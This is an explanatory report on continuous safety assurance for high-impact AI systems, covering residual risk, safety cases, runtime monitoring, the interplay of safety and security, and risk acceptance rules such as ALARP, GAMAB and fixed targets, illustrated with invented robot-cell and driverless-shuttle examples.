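# Continuous safety assurance for high-impact AI systems: residual risk, runtime monitoring and dynamic safety cases

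## What continuous safety assurance is, and how safety differs from security

Continuous safety assurance is the practice of showing, by argument and evidence, that a system able to injure people is safe enough to use, and of checking for as long as it runs that the argument still holds. Engineers in aviation, rail, nuclear power and medicine have made such arguments for decades. The continued checking has become more important with learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Learned components now drive cars and read medical scans, and large language models operate computers on their users' behalf. Makers update them often, the world around them changes, and nobody can list beforehand every situation they will meet, so an approval given at release becomes less reliable over time. Security specialists work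 on the same systems with their own methods, and the two disciplines hinder each other more often than an outsider might expect.

### The basic terms, in one robot cell

An industrial robot arm usually works inside a cell, an area that people should enter only when the arm is slow or still. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, a guidance page for companies, includes among its examples a computer vision system that detects a person in such a cell and triggers a stop. Imagine a factory that has one. (The factory and its numbers are an invention, for illustration only.)

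The *harm* to prevent is an injury, say a crushed hand. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the arm moving at full speed while somebody stands within its reach. The person may still step back in time, so a hazard doesn't always end in an accident. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Suppose that workers step into the cell 5,000 times a year while the arm is running, and that the camera's model misses one entry in 10,000. The hazard then arises about once every two years. If the arm strikes somebody on one in ten of those occasions, the factory should expect one serious injury every 20 years.

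The factory adds a pressure-sensitive floor mat, which stops the arm through a separate circuit and fails to respond to one step in 100. The hazard now arises only when the camera and the mat fail on the same entry, about once in 200 years, and the expected injury rate falls to one in 2,000 years. The risk that remains after all the protective measures are in place is the *residual risk*. Deciding whether to tolerate it requires a separate risk acceptance criterion. The calculation assumes that the camera and the mat fail for unrelated reasons, which is reasonable for worn-out parts but wrong for an intruder who can switch off both.

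All these figures apply to particular conditions: a lit hall, one type of arm, and staff in their usual work clothes. The conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work make up its *operational design domain*, or ODD, a term from automated driving. A *safety case* combines all this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the cell, the argument would be roughly that the hazard arises less than once in 200 years within this ODD because two independent devices guard against it, with test records for each device as evidence.

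### What "high-impact" and "high-risk" mean in law

Whether the law requires this work depends on the system's category, and the categories differ more than their similar names suggest. All of them extend beyond physical injury to areas such as hiring or credit.

In the United States, OMB, the White House budget office, defined high-impact AI for federal agencies in its Memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, among other things, health and safety, critical infrastructure or civil rights, even if a human oversees the decision. OMB presumes some uses to be high-impact, including robots and vehicles whose movements could cause significant injury, and the medically relevant functions of medical devices. For high-impact uses, an agency must test before deployment and write an impact assessment,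 which an independent reviewer comments on and a named individual signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system in operation and, when practicable, give it a fail-safe. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the AI function unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The Biden administration's guidance had treated "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems as separate categories, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. M-25-21 binds only agencies, so it does not cover a robot cell in a private factory.

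South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree have been in effect since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Under the English translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), high-impact AI must have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and it must operate in a listed area, such as energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities or transport. In the Korean ministry's guidelines, the area comes first and the seriousness of the impact second, according to the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025). Factory machinery is not on the statute's list, though a presidential decree can add areas, so the robot cell may well fall outside the definition here too, for a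 different reason. Enforcement begins with a grace period, which Chung (2026), in *Korea Introduces AI Basic Act to Promote Innovation and Trustworthy AI Governance*, puts at one year. Before the Act took effect, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had described it as a multi-year delay of all administrative fines.

The European Union's term is "high-risk". Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that certain EU laws cover, or is itself such a product, provided that the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. A system can also be high-risk if its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the AI Act. In July 2026 the legislators changed the meaning of "safety component" through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the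 European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), because they thought the old definition might cover too much. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A system solely for comfort or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission gives the example of lane assistance, which the maker may intend to make driving more pleasant, but which can cause a collision if it steers unexpectedly. The cell's camera qualifies under both its intended purpose and the consequences of its failure.

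Few duties follow from this yet. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, but the high-risk requirements apply only from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, which could happen quickly if the maker keeps retraining the model. Vehicles and aircraft fall under the sectoral laws in Section B of Annex I, to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The sector's own rules govern the rest. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline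 in Article 6.

### Why approval at release is not enough

Approval at release works well when engineers can specify what the system must do, analyse how its parts fail, and expect the future to resemble the present. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a University of York report on automated driving, explains that a learned component makes all three conditions harder to meet.

The factory's requirement is that the arm stop for people. Its engineers can specify only something narrower, such as detecting a standing adult at a certain distance in certain light. The factory also intends the arm to stop for someone who kneels to pick up a screw or walks behind a sheet of plywood, but the specification may not cover them. Burton and McDermid call this difference between intended and specified functionality the *semantic gap*. It widens when a machine takes over a decision from a human,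 because a human supervisor understands the intention and the context without a specification, while the machine has only what its designers built into it.

Dependence on data brings a different difficulty. Classical methods find weak parts, such as a relay that could fail. Fault tree analysis, for instance, works backwards from an accident to the component faults that could produce it. But a camera model can miss a kneeling worker without any part being broken. For this problem, Burton and McDermid turn to ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by a function's limitations rather than by faults. The standard calls a scenario or input that exposes such a limitation a *triggering condition*. Engineers look for triggering conditions, deal with those they find, and argue that the remaining unknown ones are sufficiently unlikely. The standard gives no guidance on how to set that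 threshold, and Burton and McDermid hold that some unknown conditions will inevitably remain in complex systems. The safety argument at release therefore includes an estimate of how likely these unseen conditions are, which can only be tested in operation.

Conditions change after deployment, and one group of researchers calls tracking such change *dynamic safety assurance*. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, from Vanderbilt University, starts from the premise that a safety argument holds only under design-time assumptions, which deployment can invalidate. Learned components are affected most, because they train on a fixed sample of conditions and can meet others in use. In the cell, new winter jackets may have a colour that the training images lacked. Risk can also rise without any technical change. If workers learn that the arm always stops and begin to take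 a short cut through the cell, entries can rise from 5,000 to 15,000 a year, which triples the risk even though every test result remains true.

Burton and McDermid also argue that technical measures alone cannot keep such a risk tolerable. They treat management and regulation, alongside engineering, as layers where failures start and where people can catch them. A supervisor, for example, could stop the short cut through the cell faster than any software update could. Their proposals cover only machine learning for specific tasks in a well-defined context, and they leave out general-purpose AI because it needs much more research. Their diagnosis seems to apply even more strongly to a general-purpose model, since its makers cannot state all its uses, let alone specify them, but it is less certain that their remedies would also apply.

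### The assurance loop

A safety argument can become outdated, so somebody has to keep comparing it with what happens in operation. For the cell, one pass through the loop might start with the safety goal that the hazard should arise less than once in 200 years. Tests before release supply the evidence that the camera misses no more than one entry in 10,000. During operation, the controller logs a miss whenever the mat registers a step while the camera reports an empty cell. At the claimed rate, the log should show about one miss in two years, so three misses in one month would mean that the claim is almost certainly false. The arm then drops to a slow speed, and engineers trace the misses to the winter jackets, retrain the model and test it again. The arm returns to full speed only after they have revised the safety case, including what the ODD specifies about clothing.

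The Vanderbilt framework automates much of this cycle. Its software detects when an assumption made at design time has failed, estimates the current risk from the operating conditions and known sensor faults, and selects a control action to reduce that risk. The researchers demonstrated it on a small remote-controlled car and in a driving simulator, where a wrong estimate would not hurt anyone.

### How security differs

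The loop above dealt only with accidents, since nobody dyed the jackets to fool the camera. Safety concerns harm from the system's behaviour, whatever the cause, while security concerns protection against deliberate acts. Because safety is defined by outcome and security by cause, the two fields overlap but neither contains the other. An intruder who makes the arm swing at a worker is both a safety and a security problem. A worn brake is only a safety problem, and a thief who copies the camera's video is, in most cases, only a security problem.

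Safety engineers try to prevent a system from harming people, and often property and the environment. Security specialists protect the system and its information from people who might expose confidential data, tamper with the software or make the service unavailable. A security breach can be very serious for a company without injuring anyone.

The more fundamental difference is how each field estimates likelihood. Safety engineers count failures or derive failure rates from tests, then multiply the rates. If the camera misses one entry in 10,000 and the mat misses one in 100, the cell should miss one in a million. These rates don't account for someone deliberately trying to defeat the system. Once somebody discovers a printed pattern that hides its wearer from the camera, the camera will miss that person on almost every entry. If the same person can also disable the mat, the one-in-a-million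 estimate is no longer valid. Security specialists therefore tend to grade how hard an attack would be. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, an analyst may rate an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and window of opportunity it would require. This grade helps analysts decide what to fix first, but it isn't a frequency, and an attack can become much easier overnight when someone publishes a working method.

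Safety and security work are also done by different people. Engineers from the product's own industry usually do the safety work, and they answer to a certifying authority. Security specialists move between industries more easily, and they rely on people hired to attack the system and outside researchers who report flaws. Safety engineers publish what they learn from accidents so that others can avoid similar ones. Security teams, with good reason, keep a flaw secret until a fix is available, which makes it awkward for the two groups to share a document.

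Safety and security teams also work at different speeds. Safety engineers want to freeze a configuration after testing it and study the effects of any change before allowing it, which can take months. Security teams want a fix in place within days, because a known vulnerability attracts attackers. Their preferred default states can also conflict. When the power fails, a fire door should unlock so that people can get out, while a bank vault should stay locked. If a fire door is also the door to a server room, someone has to choose whether it unlocks or stays locked.

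Writers on AI policy often use both words more loosely than this. "AI safety" can mean anything from biased loan decisions to human extinction. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but much of the institute's technical work continued. OMB's category of risks from using AI includes an adversary inducing a system to misclassify an input, but excludes the confidentiality of the training data. Misuse of a language model can be a matter of both security and safety. If a user deliberately persuades a model to explain how to make a weapon, and the explanation contributes to an injury, the intent makes it a security matter and the injury makes it a safety matter. In such a case, the label matters less than whether anyone has estimated the likelihood of harm as if users meant well.

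### Three ways in which safety and security interact

Safety and security interact most directly when an attack causes a hazard. An intruder on the factory's network could redraw the map of the protected zone so that the camera's software treats part of the arm's reach as a corridor. The camera and the model would still work, and every component would pass its self-test, while the arm moved at full speed beside a person. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek demonstrated this kind of attack on a car by cutting the transmission of a Jeep on a motorway from many miles away, over the mobile network. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Learned components add routes of attack that older machines did not have, such as patterns that defeat a vision model and tampering with the training data. Burton and McDermid list the impact of security vulnerabilities among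 the sources of technical uncertainty, next to bad weather and limited sensors. This grouping suits the consequences of an attack but fits its likelihood less well, because an attacker, unlike bad weather, looks for the weakest sensor.

A security patch can also invalidate the safety tests. Suppose the cell's supplier finds a serious flaw in the camera's software and within two days sends out a fix that encrypts the video stream. The model receives the same images, so its accuracy doesn't change, but decryption adds 0.15 seconds of delay. ISO 13855, the machinery standard for positioning safeguards, assumes that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. If the camera and controller took 0.2 seconds to react before the patch and the arm took 0.4 seconds to brake, a person could cover 0.96 metres before the arm stopped. A zone that began 1.1 metres from the arm was therefore wide enough,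 leaving aside the extra allowance for an outstretched hand. With the added delay, the distance becomes 1.2 metres and a person walking at that speed would reach the arm before it stopped, which rerunning only the accuracy tests would not reveal.

Leaving the flaw unpatched is dangerous too. The US Food and Drug Administration faced a similar choice in 2017, when it approved a firmware update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers that a nearby attacker could in principle have reprogrammed. Experience with earlier updates suggested that 0.003 per cent of the devices, or about 14, would lose all function during the update, while no attacks were known to have happened. The agency advised patients to discuss the update with their doctor at the next regular visit. The risk of failure could be estimated as a rate, but the risk of attack depended on a judgement about intentions, and no formula puts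 the two on one scale. The factory's choice is easier because it can run the arm slowly, or disconnect the camera from the network, until somebody has measured the new stopping distance.

In the remaining interaction, an attacker exploits the safety measure itself. If a system stops whenever it is uncertain, anyone who can create uncertainty can stop it. In the cell, holding a life-size photograph of a person up to the camera is enough. In July 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which took no technical skill. In 2017 intruders reprogrammed the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with the malware later known as Triton. Some of the controllers went into their fail-safe state, triggering a shutdown. The intruders seem to have caused this by accident, and it exposed them. A safety engineer might count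 all these stops as successes because nobody was hurt, while security specialists would call them denial of service. The stops can also create safety risks, because a stationary car can block an ambulance, and workers who have to restart the arm ten times a day will sooner or later tape over the camera.

### Security-informed safety and STPA-Sec

If attacks can cause hazards, a safety case that covers only accidental causes is conditional, and the condition is usually left unwritten. Robin Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud made this point in the title of a 2013 paper, *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe*. *Security-informed safety* means checking whether each claim and piece of evidence in a safety case would hold if someone were trying to make it fail. In the cell, the claim that the camera and the mat fail independently would hold for accidental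 faults. But if one maintenance laptop can reconfigure both, the claim would not hold against an intruder with the laptop's password. The engineers could make it impossible to reconfigure the mat from the laptop and cite that separation as new evidence. Or they could restate the claim as one that holds only while access to the laptop is under control, in which case someone has to monitor that access. Either way, the engineers would now be stating the condition on which the figure of one injury in 2,000 years depends.

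This approach begins with an existing argument, but analysts can also bring safety and security together earlier, while they are still working out what might go wrong. Burton and McDermid consider fault-based methods insufficient for complex systems and point to Nancy Leveson at MIT, whose *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what issues commands to the machine and what feedback comes back. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong moment, or to end it too early or too late. Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead to these dangerous commands or omissions.

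William Young and Leveson extended the method to security as *STPA-Sec*. The early steps stay nearly the same, with a wider list of losses, and in the search for scenarios the analysts consider deliberate causes alongside accidental ones. Conventional threat analysis often begins with possible attackers and their techniques. STPA-Sec begins with the losses, so the analysts need not guess who might attack before they can see which states of the system are dangerous. Applied to the cell's stop command, it could give the following (an illustration):

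| What goes wrong with the stop command | An accidental cause | A deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| It does not come when a person is in reach | The model misses a kneeling worker | An intruder redraws the protected zone |
| It comes when nobody is there | A reflection looks like a person | Someone holds up a photograph |
| It comes too late | Heat slows the processor | A flood of network traffic delays the message |
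| It ends too soon | A pallet hides the worker from view | A forged message reports the cell as clear |

Listing the causes side by side lets the analysts see which measures help most. The whole last row is covered if the arm may restart only when the mat and the camera, wired separately, both show that the cell is empty. A second camera of the same type helps when the first one breaks but not when the zone is redrawn, because both cameras would use the same map. The list of losses also has to be wide, because a list of injuries alone would leave out the photograph in the second row.

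STPA-Sec produces no probabilities, so an analyst can end up with a long, unranked list of scenarios. It also models the system as a set of controllers, which suits a robot better than it suits data theft, where every command may be valid. The results depend on who does the analysis. A group of mechanical engineers will easily list accidental causes but find few deliberate ones.

### One combined process or two linked ones

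Some organisations conclude that safety and security should merge into one process with one team. The main argument is that separate teams find conflicts between the two late, or after an accident. A joint team would have asked about stopping distance before it sent out the encrypted video stream, and its one manager could decide between a fast patch and a valid test. In a small company where the same four people do everything, safety and security may already be merged in practice.

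The case against merging safety and security is that much of the daily work has little in common. Failure rates and grades of attack difficulty cannot be added into one number, but people may act as if they can when a form has a single box for "risk". If each security patch reopens the entire safety case, either the patches are delayed or the review becomes a formality. Many people need to read a safety case, so it is a poor place to list open vulnerabilities that few should see. Standards bodies have mostly kept the fields apart, issuing paired standards for safety and security.

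| Field | Safety | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | IEC 61508 | IEC 62443 |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Civil aircraft | ARP4754 and ARP4761 | DO-326 (ED-202 in Europe) |
| Medical devices | ISO 14971 | IEC 81001-5-1 |
| Railways | EN 50126 | CLC/TS 50701 |

Frontier AI models have no established pair of this kind. Older fields keep safety and security separate but linked. Since its 2018 edition, for example, ISO 26262 has required organisations to maintain communication between their functional safety and cybersecurity staff. Governments have made similar choices. OMB keeps the acceptance of AI risk separate from the authorisation of information systems, and agencies must do both. In the amended AI Act, the European Union treats a high-risk system as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under Regulation 2024/2847,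 the separate regulation on the cybersecurity of digital products, and satisfies certain conditions there. This spares manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but it does not show that the claims in the safety case would hold during an attack, because those assessing the product under the cybersecurity regulation need not have read the safety case.

On balance, the evidence favours analysing safety and security together but keeping the daily work separate, at least in organisations large enough to have two teams. Each team could have seen the facts behind the conflicts over the patch and the photograph in a shared control structure. The differences in pace, secrecy and methods of calculation would remain after any reorganisation. The two processes still need links that people cannot skip under pressure. In the factory, these could be a register of every component the safety case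 depends on, so that a patch to the camera's software automatically triggers a check of the stopping distance, and one named person with the authority to slow the arm while the two teams disagree.

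## Setting safety goals and the residual risk that will be accepted

The factory's safety goal for its robot cell, a hazard less than once in 200 years, matched what the camera and the mat could already achieve. A company that bases its goals on what its equipment already achieves will always meet them at release, and it never has to decide whether one crushed hand in 2,000 years is tolerable. Safety engineers try to start with the hazards instead. They list them, judge how bad each one could be and how often people are exposed to it, decide how much risk to accept, and only then work out what each component must achieve. Different industries developed their own rules for deciding how much risk to accept, and applying those rules to the same machine can lead to opposite conclusions.

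### From hazards to safety goals

In an invented example, a town replaces its minibuses with 50 driverless shuttles, each running 4,000 hours a year. Its engineers ask how each of a shuttle's functions could go wrong. For example, the shuttle might fail to brake when it should, brake when it shouldn't, or brake too late. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) helps with this by starting from each part and working forward to the consequences of its failure, the reverse of a fault tree. STPA starts from the commands instead of the parts. Burton and McDermid doubt that even STPA captures all the interactions around an automated vehicle, which is a good reason to keep adding to the list of possible failures after release.

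The list has to include broken parts, security attacks and the functional insufficiencies that ISO 21448 covers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) names all three as causes of residual risk in its guidance on EU approval of driverless vehicles.

Under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for faults in electronics and software, engineers then grade each hazard's severity from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones), its exposure from E1 (very rare situations) to E4 (common ones), and its controllability from C1 (people can easily avoid the harm) to C3 (they mostly can't). The three grades give an *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL, from A to D. A shuttle that fails to brake for a pedestrian would get S3, E4 and, because it has no driver to step in, C3, which gives level D. Each lower grade takes the level down by one. However, the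 level also depends on how engineers describe the situation. If they split "a person crosses" into "a child crosses at dusk in the rain" and a dozen similar cases, each case gets a low exposure grade and a low level, even though the shuttle is just as dangerous.

A *safety goal* turns the hazard into a top-level requirement, for instance that the shuttle must not fail to brake for a person in its path. Some goals can carry a number. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes risk as crash probability times consequence times exposure, added up over all scenarios in the ODD, and engineers can run the same multiplication backwards. Suppose the town will accept 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour (one in 100 million hours) from needless hard braking. When a shuttle brakes hard, the chance that a passenger is standing is 0.2, the chance that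 this passenger falls is 0.05, and the chance that the fall causes a serious injury is 0.1:

allowed rate of needless hard braking = 10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is once in 100,000 hours, or twice a year across the fleet. ISO 21448 calls the accepted rate of injury an *acceptance criterion*, and what the engineers must show in testing to support it a *validation target*. Burton and McDermid want measures of risk that engineers can both predict during design and observe in operation. Engineers can do both with needless braking, but serious injuries from it would be so rare that the town could wait centuries to learn anything from them. The target also depends on how the shuttles are used. If they become popular and a passenger is standing 60 per cent of the time, the allowed rate of needless braking falls to a third of its earlier value.

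Other goals are stated as an integrity level instead of a measured rate. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For equipment in continuous operation, SIL 1 permits between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level permits ten times fewer, down to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. These numbers cover random hardware failures. Software doesn't wear out, so its level sets how strictly people must design, review and test it. Neither the hardware limits nor the software requirements do much to address the risk that a camera model misses a kneeling person without malfunctioning. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, left estimating that kind of risk to future research.

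### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies the same test to this phrase and to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner may omit a measure only if the sacrifice in money, time and trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk. As HSE reads the case, a company can't refuse a measure because it costs slightly more than it is worth, or because the company is short of money.

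HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts limits around this test. The limit of tolerability is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. HSE also proposes to treat the risk of a single accident that kills 50 people or more at a major industrial site as intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

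HSE calls all these figures guidelines and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite", because they are based on the activities that are hardest to control and most industries do far better. The figures also originated in nuclear power, and the document they come from, in the later edition on the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) website, cautions against applying precisely the same limits to every industry. The public would not accept a driverless shuttle that did no better than the 1 in 10,000 limit.

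The decision therefore depends mostly on the test of gross disproportion, which the robot cell can illustrate. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values the prevention of a permanently incapacitating injury at £207,200, in 2003 prices. Without the floor mat, the factory expected one serious injury in 20 years, an expected loss of £10,360 a year. HSE says its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, so the factory could have to spend up to about £31,000 a year to remove the risk, and a mat costs far less. With the mat in place, the expected loss is £104 a year, and the same factor justifies spending up to about £310 a year. The factory can then leave out a second camera, unless accepted good practice for such cells includes one. HSE doesn't allow a cost calculation to override good practice. For risks to the public, the inspectors use a factor of 2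 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high, and HSE has no formula for the cases in between.

HSE's worked example depends heavily on the estimate of frequency. A chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Over the plant's 25 years, preventing the explosion is worth £9,283, and with a factor of 10 the company might reasonably spend about £93,000. If the explosion were ten times as likely, that figure would rise to about £930,000. Analysts of a chemical process have decades of records, but the estimated failure rate of a new learned component could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation can therefore settle only cases where a safety measure costs far more or far less than the amount it justifies spending.

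### Comparison with the existing system or with human drivers

*Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), French for "overall at least as good", does not require engineers to put a monetary value on injuries. *Different Types of Risk Analysis* (2018) states that a new system must offer a level of risk at least as good as that of an equivalent existing system. Because the comparison is of overall risk, a designer can accept more risk from one hazard in exchange for less from another. Burton and McDermid consider GAMAB a reasonable basis for automated driving wherever data on the old system exist, but they warn that historical data predict future risk poorly when the system and its surroundings keep changing. GAMAB also requires an existing system for comparison, which a machine that does something new lacks.

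*Positive risk balance* applies similar reasoning but compares the system with human drivers. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving recommended it in 2017, and *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) found that it was drawing more attention than the older rules. It is appealing because human drivers kill many people, and a system that kills fewer seems worth having.

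The difficulty is choosing which human drivers to compare the shuttle with. Suppose car traffic in the shuttle town causes 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, and drunk, speeding or distracted drivers account for 5 per cent of the driving hours but half of the deaths. The remaining, careful drivers then cause about 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If automatic emergency braking prevents 30 per cent of those deaths, careful drivers in new cars cause about 0.74 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. A shuttle that causes 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is twice as safe as the average driver, about as safe as a careful driver, and about a third more dangerous than a careful driver in a new car. Any of these could be presented as a comparison with human drivers.

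The EU's rules lean towards the stricter end. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles, manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria but must take into account, where available, accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art. The European Transport Safety Council objected to the draft because a manufacturer could use decades-old national averages to judge a valet-parking system, and asked for recent data from the same area and service. The final wording doesn't require the data to be recent. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* points out that human data may also be the wrong kind of evidence, because automated vehicles drive differently and may get into situations that people rarely create.

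### Limits that need no comparison

*Minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM) limits the risk from a new technical system to a fraction of the death rate in the age group where that rate is lowest. In developed countries this group is children between 5 and 15. The railway standard EN 50126, the source of the usual figures, put their death rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. A new system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year, on the reasoning that each person lives among many such systems. The rule protects individuals well, since nobody's risk may rise noticeably, but it takes no account of how useful the system is. In much of western Europe the death rate in this age group is also now about half the old figure, so a strict reading would halve the limit even though railways have not become more dangerous.

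A *target level of safety* is a fixed rate that the system must not exceed. The best-known example comes from civil aviation. Regulators of large aircraft reasoned that about one serious accident happened per million flight hours and that system failures caused roughly a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and so allowed each one 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Designers have used that number for decades, and its authority comes more from this long use than from its derivation. Other industries have been less willing to adopt such a target. Berg (2008) observed in *Quantitative safety goals as a basis for decision making* that acceptance of quantitative goals depends on the type of industry.

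For driverless vehicles, the European Commission gives an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, which manufacturers could consider for market introduction. The figure appears in a footnote to Annex II of Regulation 2022/1426. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March 2026, left the footnote unchanged. Manufacturers may use another metric or method if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services, so people overstate the figure's status when they call it the EU's safety requirement for automated driving, as they often do. According to the JRC, the figure is based on aggregate EU accident data and does not take account of careful drivers or the state of the art, both of which the regulation tells manufacturers to consider where they can.

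Setting the limit per hour also favours slow vehicles. A rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals 2 deaths per billion kilometres at 50 km/h, but nearly 7 for a shuttle that averages 15 km/h. A slow vehicle can therefore meet the hourly limit while being more dangerous per trip than the faster one it replaces.

A fixed rate also permits more deaths as a fleet grows. The EU first approved driverless vehicles in small series of at most 1,500 registrations per type a year. If each vehicle runs 4,000 hours a year, 1,500 of them at the indicative rate would cause 0.6 deaths a year. A fleet of 100,000 would cause 40. The 2026 amendment lifts the cap, so far only for automated valet parking. The JRC suggests that manufacturers tighten their criteria over time, and Burton and McDermid expect targets to change as use grows.

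### Five rules applied to one shuttle service

Suppose the engineers put the shuttles' residual risk at exactly 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. With 200,000 hours of operation a year, the town should expect one death in 50 years. About 10,000 people ride the shuttles or live along the route, so the average risk is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year. The route crosses the road outside a school, and the school's 200 pupils bear a quarter of the total risk, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ each per year. The old minibuses, which had professional drivers, caused 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

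| Rule | Limit in this town | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target (the EU's indicative figure) | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Just passes |
| GAMAB, against the old minibuses | 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour | Fails by a factor of two |
| Positive risk balance, against average car traffic | 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Passes easily |
| MEM | 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year | Passes on average, fails for the pupils |
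| ALARP, within HSE's limits | 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, plus every reasonable measure | Depends on what else the town could do |

Under ALARP, the town has to look for further measures. A signal at the school crossing would cost £80,000 and remove four fifths of the pupils' risk, preventing 0.04 deaths over ten years. At HSE's 2003 value of £1,336,800 per death, the benefit is about £53,000. The signal would cost 1.5 times its benefit, which is not grossly disproportionate even with the lowest factor, so the town must install it. No other rule in the table calls for comparing the signal's cost with its benefit. MEM comes closest, because the signal would reduce each pupil's risk to 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is within MEM's limit.

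The pupils also illustrate the strongest objection to rules that count deaths per hour, which is that a service can lower the total while moving risk from one group to another, and the average will not show it. HSE met this problem with gas safety. In the late 1990s the average risk of death from gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, low enough to count as broadly acceptable, but some landlords skipped the safety checks and left their tenants, often young people, at much higher risk. HSE took enforcement action despite the average. It also expects companies to assess the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard, and to use several hypothetical people where different groups are exposed. For the shuttles, one of them would have to be a pupil who crosses twice a day.

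Design choices can shift risk in the same way. If the engineers soften the brakes so that standing passengers don't fall, the shuttle needs more distance to stop for a pedestrian. Regulation 2022/1426 forbids manufacturers to put the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside it, and forbids any weighting by personal characteristics when a collision is unavoidable. Those provisions cover what a vehicle does in an emergency, but not how risk may fall on different neighbourhoods over the years. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), which examined this regulation and the UN's rules on automated lane keeping, found it unclear how anyone could address concerns beyond net accident statistics in practice.

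None of the five rules is sufficient alone, but they fail in different situations, which is a reason to combine them. The town could sensibly set a fixed ceiling on risk per hour and a separate ceiling for the most exposed person, then apply the ALARP test below both. It could then use the comparison with human drivers to check that the fixed ceiling isn't clearly too high.

### Dividing the limit among hazards and components

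A limit for the whole vehicle is of little use to the engineer who designs the brakes. Suppose the town's supplier adopts a limit of 10⁻⁷ serious harms per hour, which is stricter than the EU's figure because it includes injuries. The engineers have identified ten hazards and, having no better way to divide the limit, split it equally, so each hazard gets 10⁻⁸ per hour.

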